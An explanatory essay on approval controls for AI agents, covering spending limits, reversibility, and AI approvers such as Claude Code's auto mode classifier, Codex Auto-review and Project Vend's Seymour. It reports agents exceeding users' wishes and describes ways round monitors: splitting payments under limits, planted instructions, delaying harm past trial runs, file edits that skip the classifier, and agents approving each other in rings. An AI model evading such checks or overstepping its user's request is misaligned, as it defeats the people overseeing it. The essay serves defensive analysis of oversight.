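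Like confirmation, a delay should work best for payments Ruth never intended. An overnight delay might have saved Choice Escrow's money. If Ruth has her facts wrong, a delay helps only if she learns something new, such as when a supplier calls to ask why she has ordered twice.

The delay costs no money directly, but it slows down every correct payment too. For example, a supplier that ships only after payment will ship a day later. The details can also change while the payment waits, so the software needs a recheck like OpenPort's.

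No published study appears to have measured how many of an agent's mistakes people catch during a delay. Neither Kodathala and colleagues nor Hossain and colleagues tested a delay.

### Limiting the amount

A spending limit caps Ruth's loss even when the mistake is her own, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the mistake. It also blocks legitimate payments above the limit. Ruth can reduce that disruption by having the system ask for approval on her phone instead.

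The limit has to cover the total as well as each payment. In one of Kodathala and colleagues' tests, a hijacked agent tried to move $500 in payments of $50, each too small to need approval. It succeeded every time when the system checked only individual payments, and never when the system also checked their total.

The period a spending limit covers also matters. ASU's default setting requires a new approval once a user's actions exceed $200 in ten minutes. If small payments needed no separate approval, an agent that stayed just within that limit could spend up to $28,800 in a day. Ruth would also want a daily limit, which the agent must not be able to raise.

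These tests support using a total limit against one attack. They don't show how much money such limits save in real businesses, or how often they interfere with legitimate work.

### Actions that Ruth can undo

If Ruth can reverse an action completely, she loses only the time it takes to fix a mistake. Her agent could move old product photos to a recycling folder instead of deleting them, and leave emails as drafts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which drew on interviews and a survey, found that software practitioners cared whether they could undo an action and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened.

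Many useful actions can't be undone. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 agent tools into five classes by how fully a person could recover from their effects. They put 333 in the safest class, for tools that only read information. Of the other 203, they labelled 115 (57%) irreversible and only 31 exactly reversible.

These labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi wrote with help from AI. Sufi later reviewed a sample, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions. Only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft labels, and 67 of the other 73 put the tool in a less reversible class. The true share of irreversible tools is therefore uncertain, but the draft labels may well understate it.

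According to Waghmare and Sufi, a user can undo an action exactly only if there is a full record of the earlier state, the user can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. If Ruth's agent emails a customer list to the wrong person, the last condition isn't met, because restoring a backup doesn't erase what the recipient has seen.

Restoring a backup can also do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file recovered the original text but erased changes that somebody else had made since. Working alone reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. If Ruth restored yesterday's copy of the shop's database, she would lose today's orders.

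Sorting actions by reversibility may not save a person working alone many interruptions either. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 ordinary agent runs and found that software using their reversibility classes would have requested approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 times under a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes data. Saving private copies of files before the agent changed them would have removed one request.

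Researchers have also given little attention to undoing changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories between tasks, found a way to reverse changes in only 27 of 435 works. Even fewer had a way to reverse effects outside the agent's own system, such as payments.

### Checking afterwards

Ruth can review what her agent has done at the end of each day or week. This doesn't delay the agent and takes only her time. She can't recover money already spent this way, but she can stop a mistake from repeating, and combined with a spending limit, the review caps her total loss. If her agent can spend $500 a day and she checks every seven days, she can lose up to $3,500 before she notices. Checking every day cuts that to $500.

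These figures assume that she notices a bad payment when she sees it. She should check the agent's payments against her bank statement and delivery notes, not against the agent's summary. The bank statement will show a payment she never asked for, but not that the goods were faulty or that she agreed to a bad price.

COSO's guidance for small companies accepts later review by a manager, but that offers little reassurance when a person reviews her own requests. There seem to be no measurements of how well people do this with agents.

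### Asking someone outside

An accountant or another shop owner could approve Ruth's largest payments. This is the only substitute that adds a second person's judgement before the money leaves, so it is the best protection against her false beliefs. It also makes it possible to meet the approval requirement for the supplier payment again. But an accountant who is free half the time will be unavailable for half of her urgent requests.

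Whether the check is worth paying for depends on the size of the payment. Suppose Ruth has her facts wrong in 0.5% of payments, an accountant would notice 80% of those mistakes, and she would lose the whole payment if a mistake went unnoticed. Each check then saves her an average of 0.4% of the payment. If the accountant charges $30, the check saves more than it costs on payments above $7,500.

The 80% is a guess, because nobody appears to have tested how well an outsider checks the actions of a sole owner's agent. The accountant would need to check independently, for example by asking the supplier whether it has shipped the goods.

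Ruth might ask her husband instead, which would be free. Wang and Li warn that collusion is much more likely between close relatives, and suggest barring people with such conflicts of interest from approving each other's steps. This matters little while Ruth is spending her own money, since her husband only has to spot mistakes. If she also held customers' deposits, the customers would need protection from Ruth as well as from her agent. A delay that only she can cancel or a limit that only she can raise wouldn't protect them from her, so they would have good reason to insist on an approver from outside the family.

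## When a second AI system is the approver

Ruth could have a second AI system check her agent's payments at any hour and at little cost. The second system would help only if it noticed things her agent missed. Anthropic tried a similar arrangement in a small shop, and the second agent approved about eight requests for every one it denied. Anthropic and OpenAI have since built AI approvers into their coding tools. These approvers catch most dangerous actions in the companies' own tests, but outside researchers have found much higher miss rates on tasks they designed to be difficult.

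### A shopkeeper and its chief executive

In Project Vend, a Claude agent named Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money at first, partly because Claudius gave employees too many discounts and free items. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which another agent, Seymour Cash, became the shop's chief executive. Seymour set sales targets and told Claudius to get Seymour's approval for every financial decision and to price nothing at a margin below 50%.

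Seymour denied more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. The high approval rate alone doesn't show bad judgement, because many of the requests may have been reasonable. After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Seymour also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up all the revenue from a sale instead of part of it.

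The shop began to make money, though Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite Seymour. Anthropic had also switched to newer models, shown Claudius what each item had cost, and told it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Employees had begun to tire of asking for deals. The fall in discounts could therefore have several causes.

Anthropic attributes Seymour's poor record to both agents running on the same underlying model and sharing many of the same blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price set in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead, and another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Anthropic also suspects that training the models to be helpful led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice, which is a weakness in an approver.

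### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user before running commands or changing files, and users accepted 93% of these requests. In auto mode, a second model called a classifier decides instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains that fixed rules let the agent search and read files, and edit files inside the user's project, without the classifier's approval. The classifier reviews all other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

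The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might sway it towards approval, or the text that the agent's tools return, which might contain an attacker's instructions. Leaving these out avoids some of the priming that weakened the nurses' checks. When Anthropic tried including that material, the classifier became worse at judging actions that went beyond the user's request.

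If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns control to the user. If no user is present, it stops instead.

In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders, and 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its user's wishes. That 17% is only about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The stricter first pass alone missed 6.6% of the 52 but blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Anthropic added a second pass that reconsiders whatever the first one flags, accepting more misses for fewer interruptions.

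In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. An office manager who writes "sort out the printer's invoice" hasn't agreed to whatever amount the agent enters.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for several subscription plans in August 2026, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it later became the built-in starting mode on every plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with a study of 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw a permission request for a clearly dangerous command while working on coding tasks. The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers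 knew they were being evaluated but had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual.

The study also gives a rough estimate of how much human approval adds to a model's. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only six of them, so requiring both approvals would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, which suggests that people and the model tended to overlook the same commands.

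Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack auto mode. The miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Anthropic had seen some of those attacks while making the changes, but auto mode also improved on a separate set that Anthropic hadn't seen.

### Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works inside a sandbox and asks for approval before acting outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends these requests to a second agent instead of the user. Of 10,000 actions in an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative to four of those seven and stopped to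 ask the user about the other three.

The Codex reviewer receives more context than Anthropic's classifier. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, it usually receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool results and the exact request, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The extra context may help the reviewer interpret a request, but it also exposes the reviewer to the agent's account of events. The reviewer can look up missing facts but rarely does. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

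A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer then checks the action again and can still refuse if its policy doesn't let the user override that kind of denial. For those actions, the user and the reviewer must both agree, which is closer to four-eyes approval than anything in auto mode. However, a person working alone can edit the policy, while a company can impose one that its employees can't change.

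OpenAI published error rates for the reviewer in April 2026, when it ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking. Trębacz and colleagues compared the reviewer's decisions with those of users in a sample of OpenAI's internal work from March, and the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests. The 0.9% it denied is the closest figure to a wrongful denial rate, but it may have been right to deny some requests that users had approved by reflex.

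On synthetic tests, Codex's reviewer missed 9.7% of actions in which an overeager agent did too much. It missed 0.7% of attacks that used planted instructions to run an outsider's code, steal secrets or upload data. Adding attacks that deleted or altered data raised that rate to 9.8%, though Trębacz and colleagues say most of the extra misses were less serious. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 17% for Anthropic's reviewer, which came from real incidents.

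The two products faced the same attacks in July 2026, in tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models without auto mode, so auto mode's classifier had very few otherwise successful attacks to stop. For Codex, the rate was 19.03% with neither the sandbox nor the reviewer. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, which could change the comparison. The programmer Willison (2026), who had predicted a disaster involving coding agents that year, asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

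### What outside researchers found

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests that made the user's goal clear but left the target, scope or risk vague. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked. One reason was that 36.8% of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. When an agent couldn't find the tool it needed, it often edited a file to get the same result. Even among the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it let through 70.3% of those it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the others.

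Ji and colleagues don't think their results contradict Anthropic's 17% figure, because they chose ambiguous tasks on purpose. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a Claude model also decided which actions auto mode should have blocked, and people then checked its decisions.

A later comparison, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), points to a different weakness in auto mode. It tested auto mode with an agent running on GLM-5.3-Flash and a classifier running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the results reflect auto mode's design more than the models Anthropic uses. Of 682 coding tasks, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 19.7% when the same agent model ran without any approval. Of 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command started a tool containing harmful code, 62.7% ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 71.6%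 without approval.

For example, the command "make clean" might delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on the project's Makefile. An approver that reads only the command can't tell these cases apart. Wu and colleagues paired each of the 102 dangerous tasks with a safe one that had the same request and command. When their own AI approver received only the conversation and the command, it blocked 61.8% of the safe tasks.

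The Caper system first runs the command in a sealed-off environment and gives the approver a report of what changed. If the approver refuses, Caper restores the earlier state. With this report, the approver blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and only 1.0% of the safe ones. Replacing Claude Code's classifier with Caper, while keeping the same models, cut the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm from 62.7% to 6.9%.

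Wu and colleagues designed both Caper and the 102 tasks, and the tasks suit a system that can observe hidden effects. Neither set included an attacker who had adapted to Caper, for example by delaying the harm until after the trial run. The method also wouldn't work for the printer's payment, because nobody can send $8,400 as a trial and then take it back. An AI approver for payments would need other evidence, such as the purchase order and delivery note from the firm's own records.

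Wu and colleagues didn't test Codex's reviewer, because most of the harm in their tasks would have happened inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions. Apart from the comparison that Anthropic paid for, nobody outside OpenAI seems to have measured how often the reviewer misses dangerous actions.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Better evidence won't help if both models misread it in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how different models answered multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. When both were wrong, more accurate models were more likely to choose the same answer, even if they came from different developers.

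Newer models show the same problem in law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the other models often outvoted it.

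Kim and colleagues' 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it can't go directly into the residual-error formula as c, the share of the agent's errors that the checker shares. That share also depends on how often the checker is wrong when the agent is. If the checker were wrong in half of those cases, c would be 0.3 (half of 60%). With the earlier illustrative values of 2% errors and 80% detection, 0.88% of payments would go out wrong, compared with 0.4% if the two shared no errors. But the 50% rate is a guess, and checking a payment differs from taking a test because the checker sees the agent's answer first.

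A measured miss rate is easier to use because it replaces everything inside the formula's brackets. If 2% of an agent's actions were dangerous, Anthropic's 17% miss rate would let through dangerous actions equal to 0.34% of all actions, and Ji and colleagues' 81% would let through 1.62%. Neither rate comes from payments, and the gap between them shows how much the result depends on the kind of work the agent does.

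Models also overrate each other when they make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues had one model grade other models' answers. It tended to overstate the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. This effect was strongest for models from the grader's own company. The grader also understated the accuracy of stronger models, so a weak approver may reject a stronger agent's correct work.

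Models can favour output like their own, which can also affect research on AI approvers. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Claude 5.5 models both reviewed code and classified the reviews, and the study lists this as a limitation for that reason.

### Two accounts, one party

Suppose the printer's firm has a buying agent that approves every payment and a payment agent that approves every order. Each record shows two names, and neither agent takes two steps on the same item, so the arrangement satisfies Nash and Poland's rule. But if the office manager instructs both agents, he controls both the request and its approval. An attacker could gain the same control with a forged invoice that both agents read and obey.

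According to an industry analysis that Jing quotes, people can't approve their own requests, but "Agents can, by routing through each other." Jing regards this as self-approval in practice. But his experiment left out collusion between agents, so it doesn't show how often this would happen or whether his policy gate would stop it.

Agents may come to agree with each other even without an attacker. Claudius and Seymour had their own chat channel, and Anthropic's staff sometimes found in the morning that the two had talked all night about "eternal transcendence". Nobody measured whether these conversations made Seymour more generous. In Horten's bribery game, officials who could chat accepted the same bribes more often than those who couldn't, but this result may not apply to AI agents.

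An agent may also help choose its own approver. During a vote on what to name the chief executive, employees persuaded Claudius that a colleague named Mihir had been elected to the job. The people running the project had to restore Seymour's position. If Claudius had controlled who could approve its requests, anyone able to fool Claudius could have become the approver.

A similar problem arises when one agent gives work to another. The second agent's classifier treats the first agent's instruction as though it came from the user, so a task that the first agent invented looks authorised. Anthropic therefore has a classifier check the task before the handover, when it can still compare the task with what the user asked for. Another check runs when the work comes back, but it only adds a warning.

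A firm can't prevent circular approval just by forbidding two agents to approve each other's work, because three agents could still do so in a ring. It would have to trace each agent to the people who instruct it and can change its settings, and reject an approval if the same person controls both the agent that did the work and the agent approving it. GitHub traces Copilot's code to the person who requested it, but it is unclear whether a Copilot review can count as an approval of that code.

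### Making the approver more independent

One remedy is to give the approver separate instructions and information. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent working towards a goal may treat an approval as an obstacle, while a reviewer only has to decide whether one action should go ahead. Seymour had separate instructions, but they also included increasing sales. A firm could give its approver a narrower job.

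Giving the approver separate information probably matters more than using a different model. The 15 model approvers that Kodathala and colleagues tested caught far more attacks when a trusted gateway, not the agent, described the action. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, showing the approver the whole conversation instead of only the command cut the share of dangerous tasks that caused harm from 44.1% to 17.6%, but raised the share of safe tasks wrongly blocked from 52.0% to 61.8%. Showing it direct evidence of the command's effects improved both figures. Even with good evidence, two copies of one model may misread a delivery note in the same way.

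Using models from different developers should reduce shared errors somewhat. In Kim and colleagues' set of 71 models, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs of similar accuracy. In a larger set of 349 models, the difference was about 7 points. Both differences are small compared with the average overlap of 60% in the first set. Wu and colleagues' test of auto mode combined an agent and a classifier from different developers, but most of the hidden attacks still got through because neither model could see them.

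Fixed rules don't share a model's blind spots, and arguments can't change their results. Seymour's minimum margin of 50% was only an instruction to Claudius, but a till could have rejected any price with a lower margin. Rules can also have gaps. Ji and colleagues found a serious one in auto mode, which had a rule allowing edits to project files. On tasks that involved deleting old files and other leftovers, auto mode let through 92.9% of the actions it should have blocked.

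Anthropic has also told the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to outsiders. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. But the classifier still has to recognise a forbidden action, so the ban is less reliable than a rule that ordinary software enforces.

A person can review the most serious actions, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People may review more carefully when they are asked less often. Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents for approval, though this may also be because plans give them more to disagree with.

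Both products mainly consult the user after their reviewer has refused an action. If the reviewer wrongly approves a dangerous action, the user doesn't see it before it runs. A firm therefore has to decide in advance which actions always need a person's approval. Project Vend did this for purchases by giving Claudius no means of paying, so it had to ask a human each time.

In both products, the question goes to the same person who instructed the agent. The reviewers mostly judge whether an action matches what that person wanted, so they offer little protection when the person is wrong about the facts, just as the requester's own confirmation would. Using a different model doesn't change that. An approver that checked delivery notes might catch such a mistake, but none of these studies tested one.

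### Who answers for a wrong approval

A department head who approves a payment for brochures that never arrived may have to explain herself and could lose her job. That gives her a reason to look carefully and to refuse a colleague's offer to share the money. An AI approver has no job to lose, so it lacks that reason. OpenAI warns that its reviewer is not a security guarantee, and Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk. Neither company offers, in its description, to cover the loss from a wrong approval.

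The firm is then likely to look for someone on its own staff to hold responsible. The office manager asked for the payment, an administrator switched on the AI approver, and somebody else may have written its policy, but it's possible that none of them saw the payment before it went out. Separate instructions and a second developer add more people who could share the blame, but don't make any of them responsible for the decision. With a fixed rule, the firm can at least ask the person who wrote it why the rule allowed the payment.

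Sending the payment to a person for approval gives the firm someone to hold accountable, but that person may not decide carefully. In Anthropic's study, testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused only about 5% of the dangerous commands. Blaming one of them for a bad approval would do little to prevent another.

A firm that uses an AI approver should name a person who answers for its decisions and has the power to change its limits or switch it off. That person should also check a sample of approved payments against the firm's records, because reviewing only the refusals would never reveal bad payments that the AI had approved.
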